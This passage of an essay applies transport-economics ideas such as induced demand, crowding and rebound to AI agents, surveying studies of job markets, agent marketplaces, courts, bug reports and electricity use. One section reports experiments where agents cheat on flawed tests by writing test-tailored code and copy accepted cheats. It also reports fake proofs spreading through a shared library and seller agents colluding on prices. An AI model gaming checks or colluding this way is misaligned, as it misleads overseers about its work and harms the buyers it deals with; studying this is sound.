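They describe the demand for agents as derived, meaning that people use an agent for the result, such as a good price on a gas grill. Demand for most travel is also derived, since people usually travel to get somewhere. An agent can therefore be worth using even if it chooses no better than its user would, or worse. A shopper who values time at $15 an hour and could save $40 on a grill by comparing prices for two hours would gain $10 after counting the time. An agent that saves $25 but needs only five minutes of instructions would leave the same shopper almost $24 better off,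 before any fee.

Agents also make searching easier, so people make searches they would otherwise have skipped. A shopper won't spend two hours comparing kettles to save $20, but will find it worth spending five minutes using an agent to save $12. Shahidi and colleagues suspect that such new activity, the counterpart of induced travel, may matter more than the substitution of agents for people in existing work.

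They also expect markets to become more efficient in some ways, because agents can compare many sellers and should be hard to sway with advertising. But they recall that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, which largely did not happen. Sellers may respond to agents by making prices harder to compare. A request that is easy for one user to make can also take up someone else's time.

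### From a cheap application to a new rule

Shahidi and colleagues use job applications as an example of this last problem. Suppose 200 people are looking for work, 40 employers have one vacancy each, and each employer has time to read 50 applications. When an application takes an evening, everyone applies to the ten employers they like best, so each employer receives 50 on average and reads them all. Once AI agents can complete an application in almost no time, everyone applies to all 40 employers, and each employer receives 200 applications but still reads only 50.

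When everyone sends 40 applications instead of ten, employers still read an average of ten per person and still fill 40 jobs. But those ten are now a random selection from the 40, rather than applications to the employers the person most wanted. Someone who keeps sending ten will have only two or three read, so holding back doesn't help. In a simulated market with 60 applicants, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a person who sends 30 applications is about seven times as likely to get a job as a person who sends one, if employers' preferences are random. If all the employers screen with the same language model, the ratio falls to about two.

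A limit of ten applications per applicant would restore the original outcome. A fee could do the same if it made an eleventh application not worth sending. Another option is to leave applications unlimited but limit how many employers each applicant can send a special signal of interest. *Optimal Signaling Mechanisms for One-round Matching Markets* (2026) describes the academic job market in economics, where applicants can signal at most two employers. In the example, the same limit would give each employer about ten signalled applications to read first.

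Fees can burden applicants without helping the employer choose better. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) gives an example in which a costly screening rule admits exactly the people an employer could have chosen from information it already had.

Shahidi and colleagues predict that platforms will bring back some cost, perhaps by charging people for each social media post. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, already lets site owners charge agents for each visit. Road congestion charges follow the same reasoning, making drivers pay for the delay they cause others.

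Much of the argument is deduction, but some parts have data behind them.

| Claim | Support that Shahidi and colleagues give |
|---|---|
| Help with writing gets more job-seekers hired | A study of job-seekers' résumés |
| Cheap applications flood employers | A working paper and a newspaper report |
| Websites will charge agents for access | Cloudflare's existing charge |
| People will accept worse decisions to save effort | Deduction |
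| Platforms will charge for posts | Prediction |
| Agents will leave people better off overall | None; they call it an empirical question |

Crowding also depends on how easy it already was to apply. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) studies a freelance platform that restricts applications and finds no evidence that AI-written cover letters changed matching rates or wages there.

### A labour market that can grow

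Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated a market in which AI systems compete with people for jobs. It has 300 people, 25 firms and an unlimited supply of AI workers, all following simple rules without any language model. With AI at 70 per cent of the human wage and a fixed number of positions, unemployment rises by 23.7 percentage points. When firms can open new positions, it rises by only 4.1 points. Assuming a fixed number of positions is the same mistake as assuming fixed demand in a road model, and here it overstates displacement almost sixfold.

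The smaller figure depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. With a price elasticity of demand of 1.5 (ignoring the minus sign), unemployment rises by 7.2 points, and with an elasticity of 8 it rises by 0.3. Fofanah chose these elasticities rather than measuring them, and says the results show a mechanism, not the size of any real effect.

The simulation also suggests that limiting AI workers' job applications may do little to reduce displacement. When AI costs as much as a human, cutting each AI worker's applications from five per period to one lowers the rise in unemployment only from 9.2 to 8.5 percentage points. One reason is that the supply of AI applicants never runs out, so another applies whenever a firm rejects one. Wages are also fixed, so people cannot compete by accepting less.

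### Microsoft's market of buyers and sellers

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market built by Microsoft researchers in which language models do the buying and selling. In the larger version, 100 agents each shop for one customer and 300 agents each represent a business, either a Mexican restaurant or a contractor. For example, one customer wants crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches the listings, messages some restaurants, waits for proposals and pays for one.

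The researchers value an order at twice its average price if it includes everything the customer asked for, and at nothing otherwise. Suppose a customer wants flautas, which cost $11 on average, at a restaurant with live music. An order that meets both requests is worth $22, so buying it for $10 brings a gain of $12. Paying $10 at a restaurant without live music brings a loss of $10.

Agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total gain when the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, though those running on the commercial models still did better than a rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right menu.

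Agents in Microsoft's market chose worse when they had more options, although Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to evaluate thousands at once. Raising the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see. They also accepted the first proposal they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time and hardly ever chose the third. Sellers in such a market would gain more from answering faster than from cutting prices.

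All these models are at least a year old, and newer ones may compare offers more thoroughly. The market also leaves out crowding, because its restaurants have menus, prices and amenities but no limit on tables.

Sellers' agents may also weaken competition. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a game in which three to eight agents sold the same product and paid the same wholesale cost for it. In theory, such sellers undercut each other until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny.

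### Fifty identical drivers

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested agents on something that does fill up. Each day, drivers choose between two identical roads, and the journey takes

time = 20 + 80 × (share of drivers on that road) minutes.

If drivers split evenly between the roads, every journey takes 60 minutes. The researchers used 50 copies of one small OpenAI model, each with a record of its own recent journeys. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, journeys averaged 64 minutes. When the researchers added a sentence warning that many drivers would probably see the message and switch, the average rose to 95 minutes, because about 96 per cent of the agents now stayed on the same road.

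With 47 drivers on one road and three on the other, a driver who switches to the emptier road cuts their journey from 95.2 minutes to 26.4. The agents rarely switched, even when the researchers extended the runs to 100 rounds. A four-step transport model would have predicted a journey of 60 minutes, because it assigns drivers to roads so that none could save time by switching.

People given the same warning averaged about 62 minutes. Some habitually followed it and others habitually went against it, so their choices roughly balanced. The researchers also tested groups of 20 that mixed people and agents.

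| Agents among the 20 drivers | People's average (minutes) | Agents' average (minutes) | Group average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | – | 62 |
| 5 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| 10 | 57 | 67 | 62 |
| 15 | 44 | 80 | 71 |
| 20 | – | 96 | 96 |

The top and bottom rows come from separate sessions, so comparisons with them are less exact. In the mixed groups, people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents, the moderately bad group average combines a large gain for the people with a large loss for anyone an agent was driving for.

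The effect varies by model and reasoning setting. With reasoning turned on, the same model averaged 70 to 75 minutes. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also moved away from the emptier road after the warning, but never settled almost entirely on the other road. The newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default setting, got stuck even without the warning.

The same researchers found a similar problem with computer servers in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026). In one test, nine copies of Claude Haiku 5.5 each had a job left and could choose a server with room for six or one with room for two. Once they saw proof that the larger server was working again after a failure, all nine chose it, so only six jobs finished, although the two servers could have completed eight. Sharing the proof still cut the share of missed deadlines from about 30 to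 19 per cent. With two other models, the researchers spread the requests better by giving each agent a different number, without telling the agents how to use it.

Crowding can be much more extreme when agents choose how often to send requests. Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. The agents had no way to coordinate, and they wrote programs that retried requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

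### Cheating alone and in company

Agents can also affect each other by example. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions told agents to report such problems and forbade them to cheat by writing code tailored to the test. Vaid ran 17 experiments and fixed the design and analysis plan for each in advance. The experiments included 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it played.

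When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could read their teammates' earlier code and see whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw that the check had accepted a teammate's cheating, 94 per cent also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Part of the difference came from the instructions given to teams, rather than from being in a team. A third of team agents cheated in the first round, before there was any code to read. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68. The number of teammates had little effect on its own. In teams of 256 with no earlier code to read, 2 of 159 agents cheated.

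Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see six neighbours' code, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating also depends on the task.

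Tests of single agents normally give each one a clean workspace, with no other agent's cheat to copy. A rate of cheating that looks harmless in these tests can matter in a large group. If each of 256 agents independently has a 1 per cent chance of cheating, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92 per cent. Once the others can see that agent's work, they have a cheat to copy, which the tests did not cover.

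A tester may not need many agents to find this out. In many of Vaid's experiments, an agent read a record that Vaid had prepared, and a developer could do the same with a single agent. Guessing what to put in the record is harder. On the two roads, each agent's choice looked sensible by itself, since it avoided a road that everyone else was about to take, and the mistake appears only when 50 agents make the same choice.

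The percentages mostly reflect one model, which accounted for four-fifths of the agents. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the experiments do not show how often one would arise in ordinary use. Cheating can also start without a planted example. tbreak, a technology news site, describes a Google DeepMind case study in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked proofs, and within 27 minutes fake solutions had spread through a shared library to all the remaining problems. Other agents audited the fakes and filed complaints.

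### How many agents a test needs

Even a test with many agents may have too few to show how larger groups behave. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which agents meet in pairs, each choose one of two words, and score points if their choices match. They measured how likely each model was to choose each word given its recent encounters, then used those probabilities to simulate much larger groups than was practical to run directly.

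In small groups, early luck largely decides which word everyone adopts. In large groups the luck averages out, and the agents settle on the same word every time. The group size needed for this ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. That word was not always the one that single agents preferred. For one pair of words, agents running on Llama 3.1 favoured one when alone, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other. A trial with 24 agents could therefore be a poor guide to what 10,000 would do.

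Capacity per agent also matters. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents running on small models such as GPT-2 competed for between one and six places in a shared resource. Agents that differed from each other and learned from experience overloaded the resource less often than the simplest group when there were places for more than about half of them, and more often when there were fewer. Johnson concludes that simple, identical agents are better when capacity is scarce. The comparison is unfair, though, because agents in the simplest group tried for a place with a probability equal to the number of places divided by the number of agents, while the others knew neither number.

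### What the experimenters held fixed

In the road game, all 50 agents have to drive every day. Each agent in the server experiment has one job, and each customer in Microsoft's market wants one order. Because demand is fixed, these experiments can reveal crowding but not induced demand, however many agents they include. To detect induced demand, researchers would have to let people decide how many tasks to hand over as agents get cheaper, as the chauffeur trials did with car journeys.

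The experimenters also decided who had an agent. Real users whose agents did as badly as the 15 in the mixed road groups might go back to choosing their own routes, so a mixed group might not last.

Prices were also artificial. The dollar gains in Microsoft's market depend on the researchers' decision to value an order at twice its average price. Buyers and sellers did not learn from earlier sales, so a restaurant that kept losing customers to faster rivals could not cut its prices. None of the experiments with language models measured how use changes with an agent's fee, so they provide no estimate of the elasticity of use with respect to cost.

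Institutions can respond as well. An employer with 200 applications might limit applications, close the vacancy early or have its own agent read them all. Using an agent would remove the shortage of reading time in the earlier example but might introduce new hiring errors. An experimenter can test each of these responses, but can't find out which one employers will adopt or how long they will take to adopt it.

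Some researchers hope to fill these gaps by using language models to represent people. *Position: Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem* (2026) describes a simulation of 8.4 million New Yorkers, which its creators checked against census and labour statistics. But the paper warns that such simulations can reflect the model's quirks instead of the population. In the road game, for example, a forecaster who used the agents to represent commuters would have predicted journeys of 96 minutes, when real people took 62.

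## What has been measured since AI agents came into use

In February 2023 the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* temporarily stopped accepting stories because language models had pushed submissions to about five times the usual number. Shah and Levy (2026) recall the episode in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* because American federal courts have a similar problem and fewer ways to respond. A federal court cannot simply stop accepting new cases, and only Congress can create more judgeships.

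Unlike the simulated markets, cases like these involve real people deciding how much more to do once a task takes less time or money. Most of them involve generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound on request) rather than agents. Among the activities below, agents do much of the work only in programming, and probably some of it in the search for security flaws. A plaintiff who drafts a lawsuit with a chatbot must still file it and respond to the other side. An agent that handled the whole lawsuit would reduce the generalised cost further, so the court figures may understate how much filings will eventually rise.

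### Lawsuits without lawyers

Shah and Levy counted federal civil cases in which at least one side had no lawyer, leaving out prisoners' cases. Each fiscal year starts in October of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | Self-represented cases | Share of all civil cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022, yearly average | 23,210 | about 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

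The number of cases without lawyers in 2023 was already 18 per cent above the average, but their share of all cases had not risen, because cases with lawyers had grown too. That year's increase, unlike the later ones, therefore looks like background growth.

Nearly all the growth in self-representation came from plaintiffs. Cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from an average of 4,650 a year to 3,896. Growth was also concentrated in types of case where people had often represented themselves before 2022, such as civil rights and foreclosure. The self-represented share hardly changed in patent and product liability cases, where drafting the complaint is a small part of the work. We would expect this pattern if drafting had become easier.

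*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) uses an interrupted time series to compare the share of cases with a self-represented plaintiff after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with the trend before it. The share rose by 0.08 percentage points a year before the release and by 3.0 percentage points a year after it. By late 2025 it was about eight points above where the earlier trend would have put it. There was no significant jump at the release itself, which is consistent with people taking up the technology gradually, but also with any other cause that grew stronger after 2022.

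The self-represented share did not rise in every kind of case. It stayed flat in intellectual property and fell by 2.3 percentage points in social security and 3.7 in immigration.

### Other reasons to sue

Neither study claims to show that AI caused the rise. Everyone gained access to chatbots at once, so there is no group of courts or plaintiffs without access to compare against, only the period before chatbots.

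Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* proposes other causes, including household debt and the federal government's retreat in 2025 from bringing consumer and civil rights cases. Debt is a poor fit because people who fall behind on a credit card mostly get sued, which would add self-represented defendants, and their number fell. The government's retreat is more plausible, but it could explain only the increase in fiscal 2025. Self-represented cases had already passed 31,000 in fiscal 2024, before the change of administration. However, more than half of the total increase came in fiscal 2025, when both AI and the retreat could have contributed.

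Georgetown Law also points to a 42 per cent rise in self-represented cases between 2008 and 2012, from 10 to 14 per cent of the total. Shah and Levy, however, describe the whole period before 2022 as stable. If the share could change by four points after a financial crisis and without AI, a later change of six points is weaker evidence that AI had an effect than they suggest.

Another approach is to look for AI-written text in the documents. Shah and Levy ran a commercial detector on 1,600 complaints, which are the documents that open a case. It flagged 1 per cent of those from 2023 and 18 per cent of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law objects that nobody had benchmarked the detector on legal writing, and that such tools wrongly flag people who write in a second language. This concern is weaker for Shah and Levy's sample, because the detector flagged only one of 800 complaints written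 before AI could have helped write them. The detector may still miss AI text that somebody has reworded.

Using a separate measure based on features of the writing, Cohen-Sasson estimated that AI drafted 13.9 per cent of recent complaints in two large categories, counting only those written without a court form. Plaintiffs without lawyers filed 4,152 cases a quarter before ChatGPT and 6,423 after it, so about 35 per cent of the later cases are additional. If AI drafted 14 per cent of the later complaints, and none of those plaintiffs would otherwise have sued, AI drafting accounts for roughly two-fifths of the increase. Some of them surely would have sued anyway, which lowers the figure. Including people who asked a chatbot whether they had a case and then wrote the complaint themselves would raise it.

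Judges dismissed 61 per cent of the complaints that Cohen-Sasson's measure flagged for AI use, against 54 per cent of comparable unflagged complaints. Plaintiffs with flagged complaints cited more law but won no more often. People with weak cases may simply be more likely to use AI.

The courts' work grew faster than the number of cases. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, which are the motions, replies and orders in a case. Entries per court from the first 180 days of self-represented cases were 158 per cent higher in mid-2025 than before AI. Entries per case rose 38 per cent, so the number of cases per court must have risen by about 87 per cent (1.38 × 1.87 ≈ 2.58). The growth in cases is on the extensive margin if the plaintiffs are new, and many seem to be. The extra entries per case are on the intensive margin, and a forecast of filings alone would have missed them. Cases took no longer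 to finish than before.

### Bug reports that got better

curl is a free program for transferring data, with billions of installations. Until the end of January 2026 its developers paid people who found security flaws in it. By then they were receiving so many worthless AI-written reports, describing functions that did not exist and crashes that never happened, that they ended the payments.

The junk reports then almost disappeared, but the total number of reports kept rising. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), curl's founder, Stenberg, writes that reports in spring 2026 arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, which was itself more than twice that of earlier years. The share that were real vulnerabilities had returned to 15 or 16 per cent, about the 2024 level. Four times as many reports with the same share real means about four times as many real flaws found, so in this case more output did bring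 more of what people wanted.

The evidence that AI caused the surge in curl's vulnerability reports is stronger than the evidence for its effect on the courts. Stenberg recognises AI in the wording of almost every report, and in detailed duplicates that arrive when several people run the same tools. Stenberg (2026) also notes in slides from October, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, that curl's ordinary bug reports and proposed code changes have not seen the same surge. It is harder to explain why the quality of the vulnerability reports recovered, because the payments stopped, curl moved its reporting system twice, and the AI tools improved, all within a few months.

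Good reports take longer to handle than bad ones, because a developer can reject an invented crash fairly quickly but needs hours or days to assess a plausible report. Stenberg quotes an example from the company Contrast Security, where an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and returned 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, checking them would take an engineer 1,780 hours and cost $128,000, about 400 times the price of the scan. Checking only the 1,000 findings rated most serious would still cost about $36,000. These are a security company's figures for a single application, but they show why halving the price of scanning would do little to help the people who receive the reports.

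Other projects report the same pressure. When Stenberg asked online, more than two dozen confirmed it, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, though projects with nothing to report had less reason to answer. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* describes kernel maintainers as overwhelmed. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) covers a Linux Foundation survey in which maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern.

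Bug hunting may differ from road traffic because old code contains a limited number of mistakes, whereas drivers can keep making trips indefinitely. A HAProxy developer who replied to Stenberg's post thinks projects are working through a backlog of bugs, some more than ten years old, and expects fewer reports once it clears. Developers also keep adding mistakes, so reports should settle at a lower level instead of stopping. A forecaster who extended the growth of early 2026 in a straight line would therefore predict too many reports.

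### More job posts and the same number of hires

The cleanest measurement of induced demand comes from a randomised trial in an online labour market, reported in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025). The market offered some employers, chosen at random, an AI-written first draft of their job post. Those employers spent 44 per cent less time writing and were 19 per cent more likely to post a job. Because the offer was randomised, background growth cannot explain the difference.

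If the elasticity is constant, these figures imply that the elasticity of posting with respect to writing time is about −0.3. Writing is only part of an employer's work in hiring, which also includes reading applications and conducting interviews. The elasticity with respect to the generalised cost of hiring should therefore be larger in magnitude, just as driving responds more to the whole cost of a trip than to fuel prices.

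The number of hires did not rise. *More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives slightly different estimates that show why. Employers with the AI draft were 20 per cent more likely to post a job, but each post was 18 per cent less likely to lead to a hire, so the number of hires stayed about the same (1.20 × 0.82 ≈ 0.98). Each post also attracted 5 per cent more applications, so total applications rose by about 26 per cent.

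The extra posts came mostly from employers who were less serious about hiring. An employer who posts a job only because it now takes half an hour instead of an hour gains little from posting it, just as a traveller gains little from a trip made only because the road became faster. Jobseekers wasted time applying, and Wiles and Horton estimate that they lost six times as much per post as employers saved.

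The evidence on applicants is weaker. In 2025 LinkedIn reported that job applications had risen 45 per cent in a year. Many people blamed AI, but the figure only compares two dates, and more people looking for work would also have raised it.

The freelance platform Freelancer.com offers a better comparison because in April 2023 it gave some members, but not others, a tool that writes cover letters. *Signaling in the Age of AI* covers 5.8 million applications to 114,000 jobs around that date. Hiring, pay, and the numbers of jobs posted and completed held steady. Applications did not surge across the market as a whole, and one likely reason is that the site limits them. Free members can send six a month, members who pay $4.99 can send 50, and those who pay $8.95 can send 100.

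After the tool's launch, a letter tailored to the job became a weaker sign of a good candidate. The correlation between tailoring and getting a reply fell by 52 per cent, while the correlation between the worker's reputation on the site and getting a reply rose by 22 per cent. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, also found that tailoring became less informative. Before language models, an application that was one standard deviation more tailored helped a candidate as much as asking for $26 less. In their simulation of the same market without informative letters, the most able fifth of workers got 19 per cent fewer jobs and the least able fifth got 14 per cent more. In the actual market, the number of jobs completed did not fall in the five months after the tool's launch, although completion is a crude measure of quality.

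### Ninety thousand songs a day

*AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that the streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. On peak days they make up more than half of all uploads. They account for only 1 to 3 per cent of plays, and in 2025 up to 85 per cent of those plays were fraudulent, generated by people trying to collect royalties on their own uploads or otherwise manipulate the counts. If the same proportion applied now, genuine listening to AI tracks could be as low as 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all plays.

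Deezer's software detects these tracks one by one, so no study design is needed to attribute them to AI. The detections don't show how much AI has increased total uploads, however. AI has roughly doubled uploads on peak days if musicians still upload as many tracks of their own as they would have without it, but the increase is smaller if some of them have switched to generators.

The figures also don't measure what listeners would choose for themselves, because Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, which must reduce the number of plays. Listeners also often fail to notice AI tracks. In Wendel's *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (2026), 74 per cent of streaming users did not think they had AI music in their playlists, while Deezer's records show that 57 per cent of its users do. If both figures described the same people, at least 31 per cent would have AI music without knowing it.

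### Forty-five times as much code

Agents, as opposed to chatbots, have been most active in programming. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports, citing Anthropic's October securities filing, that Claude now writes more than 90 per cent of the company's code. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) adds that the daily amount of code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

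The baseline is the same company two years earlier, when it had weaker models and different projects. There is no comparison group, though it is hard to think of anything except AI that could multiply code by 45. The 45-fold increase is also hard to reconcile with the figure for Claude's share of the code. If people still wrote a tenth of the code, each engineer would personally be writing about 4.5 times as much as in 2024. More likely, Claude's share is nearer 98 per cent, or the two figures count different things.

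A company can have far more code without getting much more done, because code is only one input. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 30 of them spent writing code and 70 waiting for experiments and interpreting the results. If the code is written 45 times faster, the 30 days shrink to less than one and the project takes about 71 days, which makes progress 1.4 times as fast. Even instant code would make it only about 1.43 times as fast, unless the other 70 days shrank too.

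Google DeepMind's experience fits this arithmetic. In October the laboratory reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). An internal index of its models' abilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

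Both statements could be true. AI may have become more useful in the time between them, and even a major contribution from AI would not necessarily make progress faster than before. If each advance is harder than the last, progress might have slowed without AI, in which case a steady index would hide a real benefit. Comparing the index with its own past values has the same flaw as judging induced traffic by whether a road's count exceeds the forecast. Neither statement includes an estimate of how fast the laboratory would have progressed without AI.

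### Who lost work

In the courts, some people might have sued on their own instead of using a lawyer. Shah and Levy call these plaintiffs switchers, and they call people who would otherwise not have sued entrants. They describe the number of cases with lawyers as essentially flat, which they take as a sign that there were few switchers, unless new clients took the switchers' place.

Their own totals suggest that the number of cases with lawyers grew. There were about 31,170 more civil cases in 2025 than the earlier average, and 18,280 of the additional cases were self-represented. The other 12,890 amount to a rise of nearly 7 per cent in cases with lawyers. Cohen-Sasson, using a different period and selection of cases, finds that cases with lawyers fell by 3 per cent, or about 1,000 a quarter. If that whole fall came from people representing themselves instead of using a lawyer, switching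 would explain 45 per cent of the growth in self-representation. But in civil rights, cases with and without lawyers both rose, and in the other large category, cases with lawyers began to fall before ChatGPT was released. Cohen-Sasson finds no clear evidence that lawyers lost work.

Court records cannot settle this because they show the case that somebody filed, not what that person would have done otherwise. Somebody would have to ask the people who filed, as with the Rome–Naples trains.

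On Freelancer.com, workers with the AI tool were 5.2 per cent more likely to get a reply than the comparison with other workers would predict. That estimate is fragile, and it may count some replies twice, because a reply that moves from one group to the other adds to the first and subtracts from the second. If two equal groups of workers each get 100 replies and the tool moves three to the group that has it, the totals become 103 and 97. The gap is six, although the workers with the tool gained only three replies and employers sent no more than before. A study of a new road makes the same mistake when it compares that road with one that lost traffic to it.

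With the number of jobs fixed, newcomers are more likely to lose out, because employers who no longer trust cover letters look at past work instead. *Generative AI and firm candidate dynamics in the labor market* found a similar shift in occupations highly exposed to AI. Candidates contacted firms more often but got fewer interviews that way, while firms contacted fewer candidates but got more interviews from doing so. The total number of interviews did not change, so counting interviews alone would have missed the shift.

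### Fees, caps and filters

Institutions that could change their rules did so quickly. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, recounts that curl first asked people submitting reports to declare whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Banned users opened new accounts. Public shaming helped a little, but the junk reports stopped only after curl stopped paying for reports.

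Economists usually propose fees to reduce crowding. In an interview with MIT Sloan, Emma Wiles suggests charging employers ten cents or a dollar for each job post, so that a post once again shows some intention to hire. The federal courts are a less encouraging example, because they already charge $405 and people filed the cases anyway. Suppose drafting a complaint used to take 40 hours that the plaintiff valued at $20 each, so that filing cost $1,205 in total. If AI cuts the drafting to ten hours, the total falls to $605. The court would have to charge $1,005 to restore the old deterrent, and that would turn away people with good claims and little money, a drawback that a one-dollar fee for a job post does not have.

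Courts have mostly responded case by case. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* cites a database of rulings that found improper use of AI, such as citing invented precedents. The database recorded two such rulings in February 2025 and 52 in February 2026. Some of that growth may be due to judges and opponents having learned to check for improper use.

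A cap works without anyone having to judge quality. Freelancer.com had one before AI arrived, but the study includes no similar site without a cap, so it is hard to credit the cap with the lack of disruption that followed. Filters let more through, but someone has to run them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. At most about one finding in twenty reached a maintainer. The findings still had to be checked, but the two companies paid for that work instead of leaving it to volunteers.

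Deezer labels AI tracks, withholds royalties for fraudulent plays and plans a switch that lets users hide all AI music. In July 2026 it also announced that it would delete tracks linked to fraud and tracks that nobody had played for months (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*). Uploads have still kept rising. Deezer's measures protect listeners and the royalty pool, but uploading remains cheap, and somebody who expects most tracks to earn nothing may respond by uploading more.

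Institutions also use AI themselves. curl now uses AI tools to review its code, which may catch flaws before outsiders report them. In hiring, a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, found that about a quarter fewer took part when they learned that AI would do the matching. Automated screening could therefore reduce the number of applications as well as process them faster, but this would not be an improvement if the drop came from good candidates leaving. The experiment measured the effect of telling jobseekers about the AI, so employers who don't disclose theirs might not see a drop.

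### Electricity

Data centres worldwide used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures reported in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (Enlit World, 2026). The agency expects them to use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 under governments' stated policies, growth of about 16 per cent a year. AI facilities account for around three-quarters of the increase, or some 390 terawatt-hours, according to *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026). These figures do not separate agents from other AI, and the 2030 total and the increase are projections.

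Computing keeps getting more efficient, so the growth has to come from more use. Economists call it a rebound effect when people use more of something because it has become more efficient, and so cancel part of the saving:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving).

Suppose a set of AI tasks uses 100 units of electricity, and a new model uses 40 per cent less per task. The expected saving is 40 units. If people respond by running 50 per cent more tasks, electricity use falls only to 90 units, so the actual saving is 10 units and the rebound is 75 per cent. If they run more than two-thirds more tasks, electricity use rises.

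Anthropic's accounts contain numbers that look suited to this formula. Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40 per cent compared with Opus 5, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). The company's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Rijo, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, 2026). Spending rose fourteenfold while tasks got cheaper, which is consistent with a very large rebound.

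The price comparison covers one change of model, but the revenue comparison covers a whole year, in which the models also gained abilities that customers could not previously buy. Some of the new spending replaced purchases from other AI companies, or work that people did on ordinary computers. Cost per task also differs from electricity per task, because a company can cut its prices without using less power. To estimate the rebound, a researcher would need the number of tasks and the electricity used per task, both for customers who got the cheaper model and for similar customers who did not.

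The International Energy Agency says that slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are limiting the growth of data centres. While those limits last, a more efficient model mostly lets the same data centres serve more users, and total electricity use depends on how fast companies can build more of them. An elasticity estimated in these years would therefore partly reflect delays in connecting data centres to the grid.

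## How to forecast the indirect effects of AI agents with methods tested in transport

Of the AI cases so far, only the trial of AI-written job posts produced a clean elasticity, and it covers one task on one website. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), a review of environmental research, describes the work on AI's systemic effects as limited and mostly conceptual, with 31 per cent of those studies looking at rebound. Anyone forecasting what agents will do to a court, a journal or a grant office therefore has few estimates to use. But many of the transport forecasts that went badly wrong left out an identifiable step, so the transport record suggests a procedure.

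1. Define the activity and the shared resource, and include the places the activity could come from. A model of Auckland alone counts the driving that newcomers add there but not the driving they stopped doing elsewhere.
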